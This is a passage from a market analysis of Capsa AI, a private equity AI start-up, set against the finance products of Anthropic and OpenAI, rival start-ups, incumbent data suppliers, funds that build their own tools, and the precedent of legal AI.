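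Part of this argument is sound. In several tests the same model scored very differently depending on the software around it, so a product built for private equity can beat a general model used on its own. But the laboratories now sell their models with search, Office tools and written instructions for finance work, and a specialist has to beat the whole package.

### The laboratories' finance products

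Anthropic launched a finance version of Claude in July 2025 and was the dominant AI supplier on Wall Street by May 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic deepens its ties to Wall Street* (2026). Its closest product to Capsa AI's is a private equity plugin, a package of written instructions and data connections that a customer adds to Claude. Constellation Research's *Anthropic expands Cowork plugins across enterprise functions* covered this plugin and others in February 2026.

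Anthropic's private equity plugin finds and screens deals, works through due diligence checklists, drafts investment memos and monitors the companies a fund owns, according to the company's *Install financial services plugins*. Anthropic's *Private Equity* suggests asking the plugin for healthcare software companies with revenue of $20–50 million. It covers most of what Capsa AI sells to deal teams and comes with every paid plan.

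In May Anthropic added ten agents for tasks such as building financial models and checking valuations. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* also announced a connection to SS&C Intralinks data rooms, which lets Claude search a seller's documents. The page quotes Carlyle, one of the world's largest private capital firms, calling Claude "a core tool" for work from investing to portfolio management. Anthropic chose the testimonial, but it names a customer of the kind that Capsa AI describes without naming.

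Both laboratories launched another finance product in September 2026, and neither was mainly for private equity. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026) describes software for investment banking and equity research, designed with Morgan Stanley and Evercore. Anthropic followed four days later with Claude for Financial Advisors, which helps wealth advisers prepare for client meetings and review portfolios, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Anthropic mira consultores financeiros com nova ferramenta do Claude* (2026). *Anthropic’s 'big deal' Claude for Financial Advisors feels the love* (Rogers, 2026) reports great excitement about the product at a wealth management festival, but a buyout firm has little use for it.

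| Product | Released | Main users | Overlap with Capsa AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private equity plugin for Claude | February 2026 | Deal teams | Screening, due diligence, memos, monitoring |
| Ten finance agents for Claude | May 2026 | Banks, insurers, asset managers | Financial models, data room search, Office files |
| ChatGPT for Financial Services | September 2026 | Investment bankers, equity researchers | Financial models, templates, citations |
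| Claude for Financial Advisors | September 2026 | Wealth advisers | Very little |

OpenAI's product is the more serious threat to Capsa AI of the two launched in September. OpenAI plans to expand it into other parts of finance, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services*, reports that the company hopes to win over investment firms as well as banks. The software already connects to Datasite, which runs data rooms, and to Intapp, which owns DealCloud, a deal database that many private equity firms use. One of OpenAI's sample screens breaks down the value created in a leveraged buyout. OpenAI would have to change little of this for a private equity version.

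The laboratories have also formed companies with private equity firms. Quartz (2026) reported a $1.5 billion venture between Anthropic, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs to bring Claude into the daily work of mid-sized companies. OpenAI set up its own venture in May with TPG, Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield, according to the Chinese report *Anthropic进军欧洲咨询业，加速抢食传统IT咨询市场* (财联社, 2026).

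These ventures sell mainly to businesses, and InvestmentNews' *Anthropic rolls out financial services agents* notes that both laboratories are especially interested in those owned by private equity firms. The laboratories' engineers would work at the companies a fund has bought, not with the fund's deal team, so the ventures don't replace Capsa AI. But several of the largest firms Capsa AI could sell to now have a financial stake in a laboratory's success, and probably have easy access to its engineers.

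### Start-ups with more money

Rogo, founded in 2022, sells AI software to investment banks and private equity firms. Rogo's *Our $160M Series D and the Road Ahead* announced a round led by the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, with J.P. Morgan's growth fund among the investors. Chowdhry reports in *Rogo Raises $160 Million Series D To Scale Agentic AI Platform* that more than 35,000 people at over 250 institutions use the software. Rogo has raised about 16 times as much as Capsa AI. It had 193 employees in July 2026, while Capsa AI reported 14 in June.

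| Company | Money raised | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Rogo | $314 million | Over 250 institutions |
| Hebbia | $161.1 million | Valued at $700 million in July 2024 |
| Operand | $31 million | Not disclosed |
| F2 | $24 million | Over 100 funds and banks |
| Capsa AI | $20 million | Number of customers not disclosed |

Hebbia, which searches and analyses large sets of documents for investors, is a useful comparison for Capsa AI's growth. Sacra, a research firm that tracks private companies, reports that Hebbia had about $13 million of annual recurring revenue in June 2024 after growing 15-fold in 18 months, so it must have started that period with a little under $1 million. Capsa AI's 14-fold growth in a year was faster, but from an undisclosed base.

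F2's product is the most similar to Capsa AI's. It compares each new loan or investment with a firm's past deals, and it began as an internal tool for Arc, a platform that connects borrowers with lenders. F2 raised a $14 million seed round in 2026, bringing its total funding to $24 million, according to AlleyWatch. VectorShift, a 30-person company founded in 2023, calls its product an "AI Operating System for Private Market Investors" in its job advert *AI Engineer*. Capsa AI's slogan is almost the same, so buyers can't tell the two products apart by their slogans.

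Operand uses unusual outside data to investigate companies, according to Shen (2026) in *Private equity research startup raises $31M*, while Capsa AI starts from what a fund already has on file. A fund might reasonably buy both. But Operand announced that it had raised $31 million in November 2026, five months after Capsa AI's round, so investors are still funding new competitors.

Clarum, a smaller start-up, tried something close to Capsa AI's current plan. Quilty-Harper reports in *AI Promises to Make Private Equity Faster as Competition Heats Up* that Clarum set out to automate every stage of due diligence, which co-founder Anton Otaner now calls "a huge mistake". The company found the final checks before a purchase too risky to automate and moved to the early screening of sales documents. Otaner also passes on a warning that no two private equity firms work alike, and that a supplier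 can change only part of the software they use.

Capsa AI has gone in the opposite direction, from a few due diligence tasks to a system for the whole firm. Clarum's experience suggests that setting up each customer will take a lot of individual work, which is hard for such a small company. It doesn't prove Capsa AI's approach wrong, since Capsa AI leaves the firm's existing programs in place and doesn't promise to replace the accountants who do the final checks.

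### Suppliers that already hold the records

Carta keeps ownership and accounting records for 50,000 companies and 9,000 funds. In July 2026, it launched plugins that let Claude use these records in Excel and PowerPoint. Claude writes the request and presents the result, while Carta's code calculates how to divide the money from a sale among investors. Users keep their existing Carta access rights.

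A fund controller at Tribe Capital told Carta that the plugins had cut one reconciliation from a week to a day. Funds that Tribe manages own shares in Carta, which is a reason to discount the praise. But Capsa AI would struggle to match Carta in back-office work, because Carta holds the official figures and Capsa AI would have to copy them. Carta has far less to offer a partner looking for an old investment memo.

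Customer databases such as Affinity and DealCloud are closer to Capsa AI's business. Ansbacher (2026), in *What Anthropic's finance agents actually do*, an article for Affinity, divides the information an agent needs into public market data, documents, and the history of a firm's relationships and deals. He argues that Anthropic's agents lack this history, so they can brief a partner on a company's chief executive without mentioning that a colleague emailed her in 2023 or that the firm turned her company down.

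Ansbacher sells a connector that supplies this history to Claude, so he has a commercial interest in pointing out the gap. His example is still realistic, and it supports Capsa AI's claim that a general assistant needs a firm's own records. That need also puts Affinity in a strong position, because many firms already log their calls and contacts there. Capsa AI has a better case when the answer is in a long memo or a scanned table. Ansbacher acknowledges that Claude can also reach files in SharePoint and Box, though this takes more work to set up.

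### Funds that build their own

The Swedish private equity firm EQT has its own AI platform, Motherbrain, and tools that rank possible acquisitions. Chris Litchford, a partner at EQT, told Quilty-Harper that competitors might pay analysts $85,000 a year to gather information about such companies by phone, while software that does the job 85% as well can serve the whole group. Christoph Gugelmann, who sold a financial technology company to private equity, said nearly all the big firms have a similar project. Both comments come from an article EQT published, but Gugelmann's claim is consistent with the size of the largest firms' AI budgets.

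*How AI is Reshaping Private Capital* (2026), by the recruitment firm Egon Zehnder, puts the share of private equity firms with a chief AI officer at 84%, close to the EY survey's four in five. These executives often focus on the companies a fund owns, so the figure doesn't show how many firms are writing their own deal software.

Hg, a London firm that invests in software companies, is an example. It has 150 AI specialists, but their job is to introduce AI at the companies in its portfolio, 财联社 reports. In a press release, Hg (2026) celebrated three years of working with Anthropic. In October the two agreed to back a consultancy with offices in London and Berlin, according to *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026). The consultancy's engineers will help European companies move from trials of Claude to everyday use, as HgCapital Trust's *Hg invests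 in new AI venture alongside Anthropic* explains. A firm with these contacts could build a deal search tool without much outside help.

Whether that would be cheaper depends mainly on the number of users. If a team costs C a year and a supplier charges p per user, building is cheaper when:

number of users > C / p

Suppose four engineers and their computing cost $1.2 million a year, and a specialist charges $12,000 a year per user. At these invented prices, a fund would need more than 100 users before building its own software cost less than buying it. A typical private capital firm has about 25 employees in total, so most should buy, but the largest firms have thousands and might save money by building.

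AI laboratories are making it cheaper for funds to build their own software. Anthropic now supplies ready-made parts for agents, including access controls and a log of every action, that a fund would otherwise have to write itself. If these halved the cost of the team, the break-even point would fall to 50 users. Capsa AI's best customers may therefore be mid-sized firms that have decades of records but don't want to run a software team. The world's largest firms bring more publicity, but they can more easily do without Capsa AI.

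### Standard connectors

Capsa AI's connections to Outlook, SharePoint and customer databases have become easier to copy. Each AI product used to need its own code for each system it used, so connecting five products to 20 systems could take 100 pieces of software (5 × 20). The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024 and OpenAI later adopted, is a common format for these connections. Each product and each system now needs to support the format only once, which reduces the total to 25 (5 + 20).

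A partner at the firm bidding for the dental-supplies distributor could use MCP to look for the similar deal from 2019 like this:

1. The firm's administrator approves the connection, and the partner signs in to the customer database through Claude or ChatGPT.
2. The assistant's software asks the database's MCP server, a small program that handles such requests, for a list of its tools. The list gives each tool's name, purpose and required inputs.
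3. The software adds this list to the model's input, together with the partner's question.
4. The model writes a request, such as `search_deals(sector="dental distribution", year=2019)`.
5. The server runs the search with the partner's access rights and returns the entry for Project Heron.
6. The model uses the code name to search SharePoint through another connector, which returns the final memo of 17 May.

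The partner gets the answer without an index from Capsa AI. The firm also has no second copy of its files to protect or delete, and changes to SharePoint permissions apply immediately. If a deal's files are well labelled, this may be all a fund needs.

The method depends on how well each system can search its own records. If the database entry doesn't mention dentistry, the assistant may never find the name Heron. MCP also doesn't make scanned tables readable or combine results from SharePoint and Outlook into one ranking. The assistant has to rank the combined results itself, using the few that each system returns. In the tests described earlier, agents that searched raw files also did much worse as the collection grew.

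OpenAI's new product is good evidence that live connections have limits. OpenAI copies data from PitchBook, Daloopa and other suppliers to its own servers and indexes it there, because this makes answers more accurate and citations more precise. It also acknowledges that connectors can be hard to use well and has worked to make the most popular ones more reliable. This supports Capsa AI's decision to build an index in advance. It also means that OpenAI already has the skills to build a similar index from a fund's own files, if enough customers would pay for it.

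Capsa AI could use the same standard to its advantage by letting Claude and ChatGPT search its index. Hebbia already offers its product this way, under the name "Headless Hebbia". A fund could then keep the specialist's search and use whichever assistant its staff prefer.

The risk for Capsa AI is that analysts stop opening its program. About 40% of its users open it daily, and they might spend that time in Claude instead, where Anthropic decides what they see and could later add its own index. Capsa AI's product would still be useful, but the company would find it harder to raise prices or sell new features.

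### Copying the index and the know-how

A fund's index contains years of its history, but the fund owns the documents and can let a rival index them again. The cost of doing so would not stop a fund from changing supplier. The example archive of 200,000 documents has 184 million tokens, and computing embeddings for all of it costs about $24 at a typical price of $0.13 per million tokens. If the archive includes 400,000 scanned pages and a model reads each for one cent, that adds $4,000.

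The corrections staff make along the way are worth more. An associate may have confirmed that the May memo is the final version, or recorded which definition of EBITDA the committee prefers. If staff have made 5,000 such corrections at three minutes each, a fund that switches suppliers would have to repeat 250 hours of work unless it could export the corrections in a usable form. The fund should therefore get the right to export them in writing before it signs.

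Capsa AI's knowledge of private equity is also less exclusive than it was. Anthropic's *Financial-services-plugins ic-memo* is a public text file with instructions for drafting an investment committee memo from due diligence findings, financial analysis and deal terms. A firm can add its own terms and formats to files like this without writing code. Any supplier can also start from these files, though they won't match what a good associate has learned in five years.

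Clarum's founders learned about analysts' chores when several investment firms let the start-up's engineers sit with their analysts, who kept building similar models and one-page summaries. Otaner estimated that six hours of coding would permanently eliminate one of these chores. Oezduezenciler's 50 due diligence investigations gave Capsa AI a head start in choosing which chores to automate, but a competitor with access to a few analysts can identify many of the same ones.

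It is harder to learn how a particular fund thinks, such as how much debt its partners will actually accept. Capsa AI can learn this by working closely with a customer, but so can the fund's own engineers or a laboratory's consultants. The customer also keeps much of this knowledge and can explain it to the next supplier.

### Freedom to switch models

A specialist can offer models from several laboratories, while Anthropic and OpenAI have little reason to put each other's models in their finance products. This is valuable because the leaders change. Anthropic's share of American companies' AI spending had risen to 40% by early 2026, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50% to 27%, according to Quartz. Different models also do best on different tests of finance work, so a fund might want one for screening and another for building the financial model of a buyout.

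But nearly every specialist can do the same. F2 uses Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini together with its own tools, and a fund that builds its own software can rent any of these models too. Switching also takes work, since engineers have to retest their instructions and checks with each new model. The ability to switch protects Capsa AI if one laboratory's models fall behind, but it doesn't protect the company from other start-ups.

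Renting models from a competitor also makes it harder for Capsa AI to compete on price. Suppose Capsa AI charges a customer $100 and pays a laboratory $25 of that for the model. If running the model costs the laboratory $10, it can sell a similar product for $85 and still have the same $75 left for other costs and profit. Capsa AI can respond by sending easy questions to a much cheaper model.

OpenAI also plans to train its models to find and interpret the financial data built into its product. Capsa AI will probably gain some of this skill through the models it rents, but it would have to negotiate its own contracts for the data, which OpenAI's customers get without separate contracts.

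### The cost of leaving

Because Capsa AI works on top of a fund's existing programs, it is easier to install than a new customer database, and also easier to remove. The documents stay in SharePoint and the emails in Outlook, so a fund can try a rival for a month on the same questions while it keeps using Capsa AI. A fund that leaves Carta, by contrast, has to move its official accounts.

A fund that leaves Capsa AI still has to review a new supplier's security, connect its systems again and retrain its analysts, and it may have signed a contract for several years. These obstacles will delay some departures, but they won't keep customers if the product becomes clearly worse than the alternatives. Capsa AI's retention figure covers too little of its business to show how much these obstacles discourage customers from leaving.

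Capsa AI's platform would be harder to give up if it held records that exist nowhere else. Its document editor could come to hold such records, as people use it to discuss memos and explain why they changed a figure. Those comments would also improve later searches. But a careful fund will want copies in its own files, just as it wants to keep the memos of a partner who leaves.

### Learning from one fund or from all of them

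In 2024 Espinosa expected Capsa AI to improve by learning from a wide range of deals. A better product would attract more customers, who would bring in more deals, in a "virtuous cycle". This would be the company's best protection, because a new rival would have no deals to learn from. But Capsa AI's no-training promise rules out the most direct way to learn from those deals.

The platform can still improve for an individual fund without training a model. When an associate corrects a label or files a new memo, the software adds it to that fund's index, and the next search can use it. F2 similarly doesn't train on clients' data, but it says its product improves with each transaction because the client's own deal history grows.

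Learning within each fund helps Capsa AI keep customers but does little to help it win new ones. Suppose it has 30 customers with 200 indexed deals each. A model trained on all of these deals would let a new customer benefit from 6,000 deals on its first day. Because learning is confined to each fund, existing customers benefit only from their own 200 deals, and a new customer starts with whatever it has on file. A rival bidding for that customer would start with the same files.

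Capsa AI can use some customer feedback to improve its product for every customer without using confidential documents. If analysts at several funds report that the software picked the wrong EBITDA figure, an engineer can add a check for conflicting definitions and test it on invented accounts. Capsa AI's contracts determine whether it may also study what people search for or which answers they reject.

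The laboratories face a similar limit. OpenAI doesn't train on firms' business data by default, but it says its work with partners such as Morgan Stanley will inform how it trains its models. It can also pay experts to create realistic deals, which requires no customer files but costs more than Capsa AI can easily afford. Espinosa's cycle may well run faster for OpenAI than for the company he was describing.

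### What happened in law

Legal AI is the closest precedent because specialists there grew quickly using other companies' models before the laboratories entered their market. Harvey announced in August 2025 that its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million, three years after its founding. Investors valued its rival Legora at $1.8 billion that October. These figures are good evidence that a company can grow large without owning a leading model, but they predate Anthropic's release of its own tools for lawyers.

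Bousquette (2026) reported in *Anthropic Pushes Claude Deeper Into Knowledge Work* that those tools came out early in 2026 and that Anthropic added the finance plugins soon afterwards. Investors were alarmed, and within weeks Anthropic's releases had wiped over $800 billion from the value of software companies, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic launches AI tools for investment banking, HR and design*.

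Anthropic then started working with some of the companies it seemed to threaten. On 24 February it announced a connector for Harvey (Moen, *Anthropic Rolls Out Enterprise Plugin Marketplace for Claude AI*, 2026). Shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, rose by as much as 14% that day, and shares in the financial data company FactSet also rose (Wallstreetcn, *Don't disrupt, cooperate! Anthropic upgrades enterprise-level AI tools*, 2026). In May, FactSet shares fell by as much as 8.1% when Anthropic released its ten finance agents (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Unveils AI Agents to Field Financial Services Tasks*, 2026), although the two companies were still partners. Such large swings are better evidence of investors' nerves than of which companies will lose customers.

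Revenue is a better guide. *Rogo, Hebbia Revenue Rises as Claude Finance Threat Looms*, in The Information, reported growth at two of Capsa AI's larger rivals as Claude moved into finance. A laboratory's arrival hasn't stopped specialists from selling, at least for now, but the laboratory could still take most of the new business. If a specialist with 10% of the market doubles its revenue while the market triples, its share falls to under 7%.

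Private equity firms are also much smaller than large law firms, which makes Harvey's growth hard to repeat. A large law firm can have over a thousand lawyers, while a typical private capital firm has perhaps a dozen investment staff. At the hypothetical price of $12,000 per user, Capsa AI would need about 8,300 users, or nearly 700 typical firms, to reach $100 million a year. That is under 4% of the world's private capital firms, but each would need its own connections and security review, and many would want their own copy of the software.
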